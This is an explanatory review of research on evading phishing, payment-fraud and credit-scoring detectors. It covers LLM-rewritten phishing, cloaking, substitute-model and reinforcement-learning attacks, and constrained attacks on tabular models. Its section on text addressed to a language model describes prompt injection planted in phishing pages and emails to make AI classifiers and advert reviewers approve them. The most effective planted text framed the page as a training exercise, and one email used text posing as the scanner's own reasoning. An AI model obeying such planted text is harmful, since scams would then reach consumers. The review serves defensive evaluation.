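Attackers can use a language model to reword a message once, or run it in a loop that rewrites the message, checks it against a detector and keeps the versions that best evade it. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 studies of phishing written with language models and found examples of both methods. They also tested ten detectors, five academic and five commercial, and concluded that a defence needs testing against several models and several ways of rewriting.

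Early experiments found moderate effects. Thapa, Chahal and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era*, summarise earlier work in which simple rewording lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points for naive Bayes, 6.1 for logistic regression (which also adds up weights) and 3.2 for the language model GPT-4. When the rewriting model was given examples to follow, accuracy fell by 6.5, 8.25 and 4.24 points respectively.

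A fall in accuracy can understate how many more phishing emails get through, because accuracy also counts legitimate emails, which phishers have no reason to reword. If half the test emails were phishing and only those were reworded, a fall of 5.3 points in accuracy would mean a fall of 10.6 points in recall, the share of phishing emails caught.

The strongest models seem much less sensitive to wording. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) started with 3,300 real emails, including phishing, spam and legitimate mail. They had a language model rewrite each email at three lengths, once with a well-known organisation and once with an invented one, which gave 19,800 variants. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, classified the variants less accurately than the originals, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did up to 2 points better on them.

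| Errors on all 23,100 emails | Qwen-2.5-72B | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing labelled legitimate, from subject and text alone | 1,190 | 33 |
| The same, with sender, links and attachment names added | 882 | 13 |
| Legitimate mail labelled phishing, from subject and text alone | 29 | 398 |

Gemini missed far less phishing but raised many more false alarms, so part of its advantage came from being stricter. Both models also labelled most of the spam as legitimate, which Toth and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to distinguish spam from ordinary marketing. A scam written to resemble a newsletter could be mislabelled for the same reason.

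The experiment tested general rewording rather than deliberate evasion, because the writing model was not asked to get past a detector. Its output also lacked the stray code and broken characters found in some of the originals, which may have made the variants easier to classify. The benefit of adding sender details is partly a result of the experiment's design, because a language model had invented many of those details and had been told to give the phishing variants deceptive web addresses.

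Translation is another form of rewriting. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, all now superseded, and reports that rewriting, prompt injection and translation succeeded 10–40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 caught more phishing in Bangla than in English but also flagged far more legitimate mail: its recall rose from 88.9% to 100%, and its false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 30.6%. At that rate, Bangla speakers would lose nearly a third of their legitimate mail. The published rates are consistent with a test set of nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the rise in recall could come from a single email, but the rise in false positives is too large to dismiss in this way.

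### Moving the scam out of the message

An attacker can also leave the filter with very little to read by putting the link in a QR code, which is an image. The victim usually opens the link on a phone, outside the protection of an office network. If the code is inside a PDF attached to an email, a security tool has to open the file, find the QR code, decode it and follow the link before it reaches anything malicious. The link may lead to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, which also keeps out security scanners.

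In its review of email threats for the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft counted 18.7 million QR-code phishing attacks in March and 8.3 million in June. Attacks that hid the phishing page behind a CAPTCHA fell from nearly 12 million to 2.2 million over the same period. Microsoft links the decline to its action in early March against Tycoon2FA, a service that supplied other criminals with phishing tools. Tycoon2FA's volume fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June.

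Tycoon2FA can account directly for only part of the decline in QR-code attacks. It was behind 20% of QR-code campaigns in March and 14% in June. If its share of messages was similar, its QR-code attacks fell by about 2.6 million, a quarter of the total fall of 10.4 million. These figures count only detected attacks, so they would also fall if attackers switched to something Microsoft's systems miss. Attackers often change formats. PDFs carried 79% of QR-code attacks in April and 58% in June, when Word documents carried another 40%.

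Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or an executive, can leave the scam out of the first email and make the request only after the victim has replied. Between 87% and 92% of the opening messages that Microsoft saw each month were generic, like "Are you at your desk?", and only 3–8% asked for money or documents. A filter that judges content can hardly tell these generic messages from honest ones, because a real colleague might send the same words.

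### Pages that look different to reviewers

Mail providers and advertising networks check links by sending automated visitors, called crawlers, to the linked pages. Phishers evade these checks by cloaking, or showing the crawler one page and the victim another. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of research on malicious web addresses, distinguishes two forms. In server-side cloaking, the website checks details such as the visitor's IP address and filters out visitors that look like security systems. In client-side cloaking, code running in the visitor's browser checks for signs of a human, such as a click on a pop-up or a solved puzzle, before it reveals the fake login form.

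*PhishParrot* (2025) cites two measurements of how common cloaking is. One study found it in 96.5% of phishing kits (2,831 of 2,933), the ready-made packages criminals use to build their sites. An earlier study of 112,005 phishing sites found that client-side cloaking rose from 23.3% to 33.7% over 14 months in 2018 and 2019. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one study counted kits and the other counted sites, and the earlier study covered only client-side cloaking. *PhishParrot* also cites a study of 23 security crawlers, which found that they used too narrow a range of browser settings and IP addresses. A phisher who learns to recognise a crawler can hide the phishing page from it on every later visit.

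Cloaking does not raise a classifier's measured error rate, because the classifier receives a harmless page and correctly labels it harmless. Suppose 30% of phishing sites hide successfully from a firm's crawler and the classifier catches 95% of the rest. The firm would measure a recall of 95% in its own tests, but the true recall would be 66.5%. Scam advertisers can also cloak their pages from an advertising network's reviewers. A regulator that looks for scams in a public advert library such as Meta's faces the same problem, since the page it reaches through an advert may not be the one consumers see.

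### Detectors that compare appearance

Some phishing detectors analyse a screenshot of the page, so they work from much the same thing people see. A page that looks like a bank's login page but has a different web address is probably phishing. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) argues that a phisher can regenerate a page's code in minutes but has a strong incentive to copy the brand's appearance faithfully. Many phishing kits now draw the login form as an image or split its text into small pieces, which defeats software that searches the code but doesn't change how the page looks in a screenshot.

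Changes to a page's code can greatly reduce the accuracy of phishing detectors that rely on it. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) cites a fall of up to 50% from the type of changes tested in the SpacePhish research, although many of the drops in that research were small. The paper's own detector, which analyses how a page's elements fit together, kept a substantially higher accuracy on the same attacks. However, those attacks came from existing datasets, so they were not designed to beat this detector.

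Detectors that inspect a page need something on it to recognise, such as a logo. *PhishGen* (2026) used language models to generate phishing pages for well-known brands and ran the working ones through Phishpedia, a detector that finds the logo on a page and matches it to a brand. Phishpedia flagged only 15.5% of them. The models had reproduced the brand's text on 84.4% of the pages but its logo on only 18.2%, and Phishpedia missed almost all the pages without the logo. For the bank Wells Fargo, several models produced working pages more than 95% of the time but almost never reproduced the logo, so Phishpedia detected almost none of them.

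The pages escaped detection because the models reproduced logos poorly, not because anyone was trying to evade the detector. GPT-4.1 matched the logo on 78–91% of its pages for Amazon, Facebook and PayPal, and Phishpedia readily caught pages with recognisable Amazon and Facebook logos. Leaving out the logo also makes a page less convincing. A missing or broken logo was the third most common factor when people judged how closely a page resembled the original. But people still gave the Wells Fargo pages reasonable ratings, so the effect may be small. Attackers can instead blur the logo, as on some of the real pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, which leaves the victim something to recognise.

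### Text addressed to a language model

A language model can judge whether a page is phishing without a list of logos, because it can work out from the text and layout which company the page imitates. But the model receives its instructions and the page as one stream of text, so a phisher can put text in the page that the model may mistake for instructions.

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) measured how often planted text stops a model from identifying a phishing page. They built fake login pages for ten brands and made 2,000 test pages by planting each of 25 messages in each of eight places, such as invisible elements, comments in the code and faint text on the page. Four models received the code, a screenshot and the web address of each page. Without planted text, all four identified every page as phishing. The researchers also planted text in 25 real phishing pages,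 making 225 altered versions. The table gives the share of pages on which the attack succeeded, with a simple prompt and with the researchers' own defence.

| Model | Test pages, simple prompt | Test pages, with defence | Real pages, simple prompt | Real pages, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 48.0% |
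| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 20.4% |

The most effective messages gave the page an innocent explanation, for example that it belonged to a training exercise, rather than giving the model orders. With the simple prompt, these explanations worked 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast. A longer prompt with detailed advice on spotting phishing cut GPT-5's overall failure rate on the test pages to 10.1% but raised Grok's to 76.2%. Text that visitors can't see generally worked better than faint text in the visible page. Models with better vision were more vulnerable to faint text because they could read it.

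Koide and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not label a page as phishing, including when it refused to answer or gave unusable output. A system that sends refusals and unusable output to a human reviewer would stop some of these attacks, while one that treats them as a sign the page is safe would let the pages reach consumers. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

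Criminals have begun to try this. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page that advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI advert reviewer to approve the page. The attacker had concealed them in many ways, including invisible text, encoded text, several languages and text that appears only after a delay, and had labelled some of these methods in the code.

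Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI advert review in its heading, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed reviewer. The page is therefore evidence only of an attempt. Of the pages with planted instructions that Unit 42 detected across the web, 9.5% were aimed at content moderation according to its text, but 5.5% according to its chart. The largest group, 28.6%, was meant only to make a model produce irrelevant output.

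In email, planted instructions seem to be rare. Bertiger and Wescott report that the familiar kind, which tells a model to ignore its instructions, makes up less than 1% of the prompt injection they see. A month later, their colleagues Scholten and Filar (2026) described something closer to that kind in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*. A phishing email with a fake shared document also contained a passage disguised as data from the recipient's web browser. Part of the passage was in the first person, as if the AI scanner had written it, apparently so that the scanner would mistake it for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. Sublime's scanner flagged the email and identified the planted text. Other signs of phishing were the link, the unfamiliar sender and an unrelated email thread pasted in below.

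## How payment-fraud and credit models are evaded

A thief with a stolen card or bank login controls little beyond the amount and timing of each payment, whereas a scammer can rewrite every word of an email. The bank's model compares each payment with the customer's habits, so to avoid notice the thief has to keep to amounts that customer might plausibly spend.

### What the model measures

A payment reaches the bank as a few raw fields, such as the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and the internet address of the device. The bank's software turns these into aggregate features, which combine the new payment with earlier ones. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues built such features from real bank transfers, using counts, sums and averages over periods from an hour to 30 days, and recorded whether the customer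 had paid the recipient before. Some card-fraud models add aggregates about the shop, such as the number of recent frauds at its card terminal, which a thief generally can't see or set.

One payment changes these features by very different amounts. Suppose a customer has made 18 payments averaging €50 in the past 30 days, none of them today, and a thief sends €500 to a new account.

| Feature | Before the theft | After the theft |
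|---|---|---|
| Spent today | €0 | €500 |
| Spent in 30 days | €900 | €1,400 |
| Payments in 30 days | 18 | 19 |
| Average payment in 30 days | €50 | €73.68 |

The thief wants the average to be nearer €500 so that the payment looks ordinary. Raising it that far would take many large payments, and the model would score each one.

Loan models likewise combine what the applicant types in with records from a credit bureau. An applicant gets far fewer attempts than a card thief, and the lender may wait months or years to find out whether a loan was bad.

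### Why attacks on images carry over badly

An attack on an image classifier adjusts the pixels directly, but a thief can't do the same with aggregates such as a customer's total spending today, because the bank computes them. Attack software written for images might therefore return a record that no real payment could produce, such as one showing a single payment today, of €50, and total spending today of €500.

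To test how well such attacks could work in theory, Carminati and colleagues assumed an insider who could write aggregates directly into the bank's system. They altered fraud records until a neural network accepted them, and succeeded 99.3% of the time. Only 16.1% of the altered records also fooled a random forest (a model that takes a majority vote among many decision trees), even though both models were trained on the same payments.

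A small numerical change to a payment or loan record can greatly change what the record means. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies of attacks on such records, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the example of an applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field is different, but the lender would probably be right to refuse the loan.

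Because fraud is rare, a model trained on few examples of it tends to give even fraudulent payments a low score, so banks often set the threshold far below 0.5. This can defeat attacks designed for a threshold of 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) tested three standard attack programs on a loan model trained on a public set of 1,000 German credit applications. The model rejected any application that scored above 0.192. The programs, which could query the model but not look inside it, stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5 and never got an application accepted. When given the real threshold, all three succeeded on every application.

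Many of those altered applications were nonsense, and one program produced unrealistic values 87% of the time. Cartella and colleagues then forced every field to take a valid value and ruled out changes to age, credit history and two other fields, and the success rate stayed at 100%. But they didn't check that the loan's terms were consistent with one another. In one successful attack, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account cut the score from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender that held the account could look up its status.

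A thief also has few chances to experiment, since each refused payment may get the card blocked. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that the thief learns little even from an accepted payment, because an investigator may examine it later and block the card. The bank keeps updating its model as customers' habits change, although retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data. But the bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer complains, so its training data lacks the newest frauds.

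### Imitating the customer

The obvious way to evade a model that compares payments with a customer's habits is to copy those habits. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of attack on real data from one of the largest Italian banks. The thief infects the customer's device with malware, reads the payment history and sends payments that resemble past ones.

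An invented example shows how much this restricts the thief. A customer usually spends about €300 a week and has €8,000 in the account. The bank flags any payment that would take the seven-day total above €500. When the thief gets in, the customer has spent €180 in the past week.

| What the thief tries | Seven-day total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One payment of €7,000 | €7,180 | flagged |
| One payment of €400 | €580 | flagged |
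| Two payments of €160 | €340, then €500 | both pass |
| A third payment of €160 | €660 | flagged |

A thief who knows the limit stops after two payments, with €320. The model caught neither payment, so its recall against this thief is zero, but the thief has taken only 4% of the €8,000 balance. A bank that judged the model by recall alone would rate this no better than losing the whole balance in two undetected payments. The customer's next €40 of groceries would bring the total to €540 and set off a false alarm, which may lead the bank to discover the theft.

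The thief can steal again as older payments drop out of the seven-day window. If the customer goes on spending €300 a week, the thief can take about €200 a week until someone notices the theft on a statement. The cap also depends on the customer's usual spending, so a thief could take far more from a small firm that transfers €50,000 a week. A thief with 1,000 logins could take €320 from each, or €320,000 in all.

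A seller can cap losses by price as well. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to accept and which to send to human investigators. In a simplified version, an order passes if its estimated probability of fraud is below:

maximum probability = (c + f + mv) / ((m + d)v + f)

Here v is the price of the order, m is the profit margin, d is the share of the price lost to a fraud, c is the cost of an investigation and f is the cost of annoying an honest customer. Suppose m is 10%, d is 90%, c is $5 and f is $10. The highest estimated probability of fraud that the rule accepts is then 33% for a $50 order, 13% for a $500 order and 10.3% for a $5,000 order. A thief whose orders are estimated at 20% can buy anything under $130. The maximum never falls below 10%, so a thief who gets the estimate down to 10% can buy at any price.

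Butler and colleagues write that fraudsters "poke" around a system looking for holes, and that fraud can build up just below the threshold for investigation. They don't publish figures on how often this happens.

### Practising on a substitute model

A thief who can't risk many failed payments may be able to test them first on a model of their own. In their main experiment, Carminati and colleagues assumed an attacker who had an old set of bank payments, a month of the victim's history and the ability to send payments as the victim. The attacker trained a substitute model on the old payments and used it to screen possible thefts, varying only the amount and the timing. The attacker dropped any payment the substitute flagged and sent the rest to the bank.

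The researchers used about a million real, legitimate payments from 2012 to 2015. The datasets contained no real frauds, so the researchers designed synthetic ones with banking experts. The bank could inspect the most suspicious 1% of payments.

In the version shown in the table, the attacker tried to make five payments of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts, €24 million in all. The attacker knew nothing about the bank's model except in the last column, where they had a perfect copy and sent only payments certain to pass.

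| Bank's model | Ordinary frauds missed | Attacker's payments missed | Victims for whom the bank caught a payment | Stolen | Stolen with a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 62% | 68% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 87% | 26% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 84% | 36% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 88% | 22% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98% | 5% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
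| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75% | 26% | €11.7m | €5.3m |

(XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The active-learning system learns from analysts' verdicts on unusual payments. Banksealer was in use at the bank that worked with the researchers.)

The column for ordinary frauds gives a baseline for measuring the effect of evasion. The random forest missed 3.8% of ordinary frauds and 62% of the attacker's, so evasion had a large effect. Banksealer missed more of the ordinary frauds than of the attacker's, so its poor result has little to do with evasion. It still used the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted payments from abroad.

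A bank can miss most of an attacker's payments and still detect fraud against most victims. When the attacker aimed for 20 payments of €2,500 from each victim, the random forest missed 63% of the payments but caught at least one for 93% of victims. The attacker sent about 12 payments per victim. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing, all 12 would pass only 0.4% of the time. In fact, every payment passed for 7% of victims, presumably because some customers' habits made the fraud harder to detect than others' did.

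With a perfect copy of the random forest, the attacker avoided every payment that would set off an alarm and was never caught, but got only 32% of the €24 million. Against Banksealer, the attacker who knew nothing about the system took more than twice as much as the one with a perfect copy, by accepting that some payments would fail. These totals include payments that went through on accounts where the bank had caught another payment, so a bank that froze an account at the first alarm would have lost less.

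Partial knowledge made little difference to the attacker's success rate. Even an attacker with the bank's own training data got only 57–59% of payments past the random forest. Both the results and the payment data are old. The two datasets also came from the same bank, so the results don't show how well a substitute model trained on one bank's data would work against another bank's model.

Cartella and colleagues also used a substitute model to attack an unnamed production system. They submitted 44 altered frauds. The system scored 35 of them lower than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without a human check. With so few attempts, the underlying acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The result dates from 2021 but is still useful evidence because the target was a working system.

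In a more recent experiment, almost all the altered frauds that evaded one model also evaded a second. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used a popular public dataset of 284,807 card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. With full knowledge of a logistic regression model, they altered frauds in the direction that most increased its error, and the share of frauds it caught fell from 92% to 56%. They then gave the 36 altered frauds that it missed to a random forest trained on the same payments, which accepted 34 (94%).

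No thief could carry out this attack as described. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers had replaced most of the original fields with 28 abstract mixtures of them. In Fok and colleagues' printed example, the attack shifted each mixture by 2.2 and cut the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. A thief can lower an amount but can't set the mixtures, and nobody except the publishers can tell whether any real payment would produce the shifted values. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats this dataset as having no meaningful constraints. The contrast with the 16.1% that Carminati and colleagues found also suggests that a transfer rate from one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another.

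### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning needs no substitute model. A program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built such an attacker, which has neither a set of past payments nor the victim's history. For each payment, the program chooses the fields that a thief controls, such as the amount. Its reward is 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses.

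Their main test used simulated payments and no bank data. The simulated bank combined a model with a rule that rejected any payment with an extreme value in any feature. The table shows the share of payments accepted when the attacker had no access to the aggregates about the customer and the terminal. For comparison, the last column gives the best result for an attacker who only copied the statistics of honest payments.

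| Bank's model | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Copying honest payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

Before the attack, the random forest missed 18% of frauds and the neural network 19%, so a bank comparing them on ordinary test data would have had no reason to expect such different results. The program learned very little against the random forest. Much of the forest's protection seems to have come from the aggregates, because it accepted 75% of the first 4,000 payments when the attacker could set every feature, including them.

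A success rate of 28% over 4,000 attempts means 2,880 refusals, and the thief could lose a card with each one. Under the earlier formula for an attacker's budget, with a gain of $50 and a cost of $1 per attempt, the attack is profitable only if a lost card is worth less than about $18. Against the neural network, it would be profitable even if a card were worth $1,500.

The simulated bank was stricter than a real one could be. The researchers had balanced the data so that half the payments were fraudulent, and judging by its published accuracy, the random forest flagged about 4% of honest payments. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, it would raise roughly 50 false alarms for each fraud it caught. A real bank would have to raise its threshold, which would let more of the attacker's payments through. On the public card data, where the researchers randomly chose which mixtures the attacker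 could set, the random forest did worse, accepting 64–91% of the first 4,000 payments.

Real fraudsters also learn by trial and error, though more crudely. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 26 million payments at Ant International, a global payment company. In one fraud, the thief rapidly tried to charge the same amount to several cards, and after repeated rejections tried a lower amount. The researchers turned this behaviour into a rule, which matched 3.95% of payment histories that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment.

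The pattern is about 16 times as common in fraudulent histories as in honest ones, but it couldn't justify blocking a payment by itself. If one history in 1,000 ended in fraud, the pattern would appear in about 40 fraudulent histories and 2,500 honest ones out of a million. Some of those honest customers have presumably just had a card declined and are trying another.

### How far this applies to working payment systems

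At Ant International, rules and blacklists screen a payment before the software computes its features and a risk score. Analysts can also examine suspicious histories. Only one of the payment and loan evasion experiments described here, the test with 44 altered frauds, ran against a complete working system. The others attacked a model alone, or a model combined with either a simple rule or a ranking for analysts.

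Leaving out authentication makes the attacks look easier than they are. The attacker in the experiment by Carminati and colleagues already had the victim's password and one-time codes, through malware or phishing. Many card thieves have only the card details and would fail if the bank asked for a code. Asking for a code does not stop payments that customers make themselves because a scammer has persuaded them to.

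Analysts review only the payments that the model flags, which weakens human review as a check on evasion. If they review the 1% with the highest risk scores, an attacker only needs to stay in the other 99%. Cartella and colleagues considered an attacker who expects a review, and steered changes towards fields they guessed a loan officer would ignore. For one attack program, this cut the number of changes to fields they expected an officer to check from 592 to 214. They didn't test whether real loan officers would miss the remaining changes.

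Deployed models also miss much fraud that involves no sophisticated attack. In a live test at Ant International, two production models ranked only 41% and 42% of frauds among the riskiest 2% of payments. The random forest built by Carminati and colleagues caught 96% of ordinary frauds, but those frauds were synthetic, and the bank had no earlier layer of rules to remove the easy cases. A bank whose model misses more than half of ordinary fraud may gain more from fixing that than from preparing for an attacker with a substitute model. Lunghi and colleagues warn that underestimating evasion leaves a bank open to it, but that overestimating it may lead to daily false alarms and missed ordinary fraud.

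The live test also gives a rough idea of the size of the frauds that get through. When the company retrained its models on additional simulated frauds, they caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented losses of $9,738, or about $25 per payment. These sums may be small because the models already stopped most large thefts, or only because payments in that part of the business are small. He and colleagues don't give the average size of the frauds that the models were already catching, so either explanation is possible.

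## Testing a classifier against evasion

A firm normally tests a classifier on past cases that it held back from training. The result shows how the model performs on similar cases, but few of the test cases came from someone who had studied the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it much sooner.

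Models with similar results in an ordinary test can also differ greatly under attack. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 neural networks on five sets of records, including phishing web addresses and loans from the US platform Lending Club. Without an attack, the five basic designs caught between 66% and 70% of the bad loans. Under attack, four of them caught less than 8%, while the fifth still caught 54%. The fifth had caught the fewest bad loans in the ordinary test, so a lender relying on that test would probably have rejected it.

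A test for evasion has five steps. The tester decides which attacker to imitate, lists what that attacker can change and which records would be valid, attacks within those limits, attacks again using knowledge of the defence, and reports the results at the threshold that the firm uses.

### What the attacker may change

The tester first writes down the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. Carlini and colleagues point out that without this, nobody can say what result would prove a defence wrong. In fraud, the attacker's goal is nearly always to get a fraudulent case accepted, so the tester should alter only fraudulent cases that the classifier currently catches.

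*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the rules for a valid record into four kinds. Some fields can't change, such as the number of accounts on an applicant's credit record. Others must stay within limits, such as the lender's maximum loan. Some accept only certain values, such as a term of 36 or 60 months. And some depend on each other, since an applicant can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

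Deciding which fields can change takes judgement, and researchers using Lending Club's data have chosen differently. TabularBench freezes 19 features that the platform controls. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) lets the applicant change six: income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, the share of the credit limit in use, the loan's purpose and the postcode. The card balance is a doubtful case because an applicant can't type in a lower one if the figure comes from a credit bureau, but could lower it by paying off the card. The paper also lets income and the debt ratio change separately, although the ratio depends on income.

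The rules in the test should match the checks in the live system. If a lender never checks whether the instalment fits the loan, a tester who discards mismatched records will miss attacks that would work.

### Keeping the attack within the rules

Simonetto and colleagues designed an attack program called CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent) to produce valid records. At each step, it calculates which changes would most quickly increase this quantity:

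classification error − Σ penalty for each broken rule

It moves the record in that direction, pulls the record back if it has gone too far from the original, and recalculates any field that a formula determines. When progress stalls, it halves its step size. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the first start leads only to invalid records.

A weak attack program can make a defenceless model look safe. One of the Lending Club models caught 68.3% of bad loans when not under attack. Two older attack programs left that figure unchanged, but a newer one, CAPGD, cut it to 0.2%. For this reason, TabularBench uses CAPGD together with a slower search that needs no gradients. It counts an invalid record as a failed attack.

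### Filtering out invalid records afterwards

A tester can also ignore the rules during the attack and throw away the invalid records at the end. This is easier to program, but Zeng and colleagues found that it can hide almost every successful attack. Their benchmark, FraudBench, appeared in August 2026. (A different benchmark with the same name, *FraudBench: Stress-Testing Policy-Grounded Banking Agents Against Adaptive Fraud*, tests language-model agents that deal with a bank's callers.)

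FraudBench covers four public datasets and three kinds of model: a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two and a logistic regression. It tests its main attack, CAPGD, on the neural network under three protocols, with the same data and limit on the size of changes. The first protocol ignores the rules that records must follow. The second runs the same attack and then removes every record that breaks a rule. The third applies the rules after every step of the attack.

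Applying the rules involves two operations. Masking blocks changes to fields that the attacker doesn't control, and projection repairs what is left. For a category, projection keeps the option with the highest value. For a Lending Club loan, it recalculates the monthly instalment:

instalment = A × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Here A is the loan amount, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. The table shows one step of an attack on an invented loan of $10,000 at 1% a month.

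| Field | Original | Proposed by the attack | After masking and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | $9,200 | $9,200 |
| Term | 36 months | 0.9 of "36 months", 0.1 of "60 months" | 36 months |
| Monthly instalment | $332.14 | $320.00 | $305.57 |
| Open accounts on the credit record | 12 | 11.5 | 12 |

The proposed record has the wrong instalment, a mixture of two terms and a fractional number of accounts. A filter would discard the record when the attack ends, whereas the third protocol repairs it during the attack and continues from the repaired version.

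The next table shows how many altered records changed the neural network's prediction without breaking any rule, averaged over three runs. The first column of counts applies to both of the first two protocols, because filtering removes invalid records but adds no valid ones.

| Dataset | Records | Share bad | Rules ignored or applied afterwards | Projection during the attack | Projection and masking |
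|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Loans | 20% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payments | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | Simulated card payments | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| CCFD | Card payments with disguised fields | 0.17% | 0.0 | not run | not run |

On the Lending Club data, the attack without rules changed thousands of predictions, but only about 0.1% of those records were valid, so filtering left 3.7. An attack that followed the rules from the start produced 2,832.3 valid changed predictions against the same model, about 11% of the loans in the test set. The filtered count therefore measures how poorly the first attack produced valid loans, and gives almost no information about the model's safety.

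Filtering distorts the usual performance measure too. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how well a model ranks rare bad cases above good ones. On the loans, the neural network scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.105 under an attack that ignored the rules. Filtering raised the score to 0.306, almost the same as without an attack. When the attack followed the rules, the score was 0.105 again.

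Filtering can change which model looks best. The researchers also ran Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the neural network came first of the three models when the attack ignored the rules, and XGBoost came last. Filtering reversed the order. But the neural network scored 0.432 after filtering and 0.433 without any attack, so a bank that chose XGBoost from the filtered ranking would mostly be choosing on performance without an attack.

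TabularBench, by Simonetto and colleagues, similarly found that among models with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignore the rules was unrelated to resistance to attacks that follow them.

### Why loans and payments gave different results

Masking had opposite effects on the two main datasets. On the IEEE-CIS payments, it cut the number of valid changed predictions from 93.7 to 4.3. The network relied mainly on fields the researchers assumed a thief can't change, such as the payment platform's internal risk features. On Lending Club, a borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, and the model relied on such fields enough for the attack to succeed without changing the others.

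Masking increased the count for loans from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. With projection alone, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions, 73% of them with valid records. Masking left that total almost unchanged but made all the records valid, probably because the attack could no longer alter fields that have to agree with each other, such as the numbers of open and total accounts.

The low count for payments depends on the researchers' list of frozen fields, which they call conservative. If a thief can influence some of those fields, for instance by using a different device, the true number could be higher. The attack also ran for only ten steps. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to check that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate, but FraudBench reports no such check.

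As described, the rule-following attack could never switch a payment to another product category, though a real thief might lose nothing by doing so. The attack could change each numerical field by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, and each category value by at most 0.1. A category that starts at 1 can then fall only to 0.9, while the others can rise only to 0.1, so projection always restores the original category.

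The limit also doesn't reflect what changes cost in money. In the Lending Club data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, a tenth of a standard deviation is about $6,200 of annual income or $2,060 of revolving credit. An applicant can overstate income for free but needs $2,060 to pay that much off a card. Because the limit applies to each field separately, the attack can shift all the permitted fields at once. Attacks of this type succeed more often but make less subtle changes, according to *TabAttackBench* (2025).

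FraudBench has several other limits:

- The researchers used a 10% sample of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that. For the CCFD card payments, this leaves about ten frauds in each test set, so catching one more raises recall by ten percentage points. Three runs are too few to average out such large swings.
- The largest count comes from a dataset about loan default. Many borrowers who default never deceived anyone, so the result concerns credit risk more than fraud.
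- A changed prediction counts in either direction. If the attack makes a good loan look bad, that counts as a success, although no borrower would want it. TabularBench avoids this by altering only bad cases that the model catches.
- The researchers ran the rule-following attack on the neural network but not on XGBoost alone, which is closer to what many firms use.

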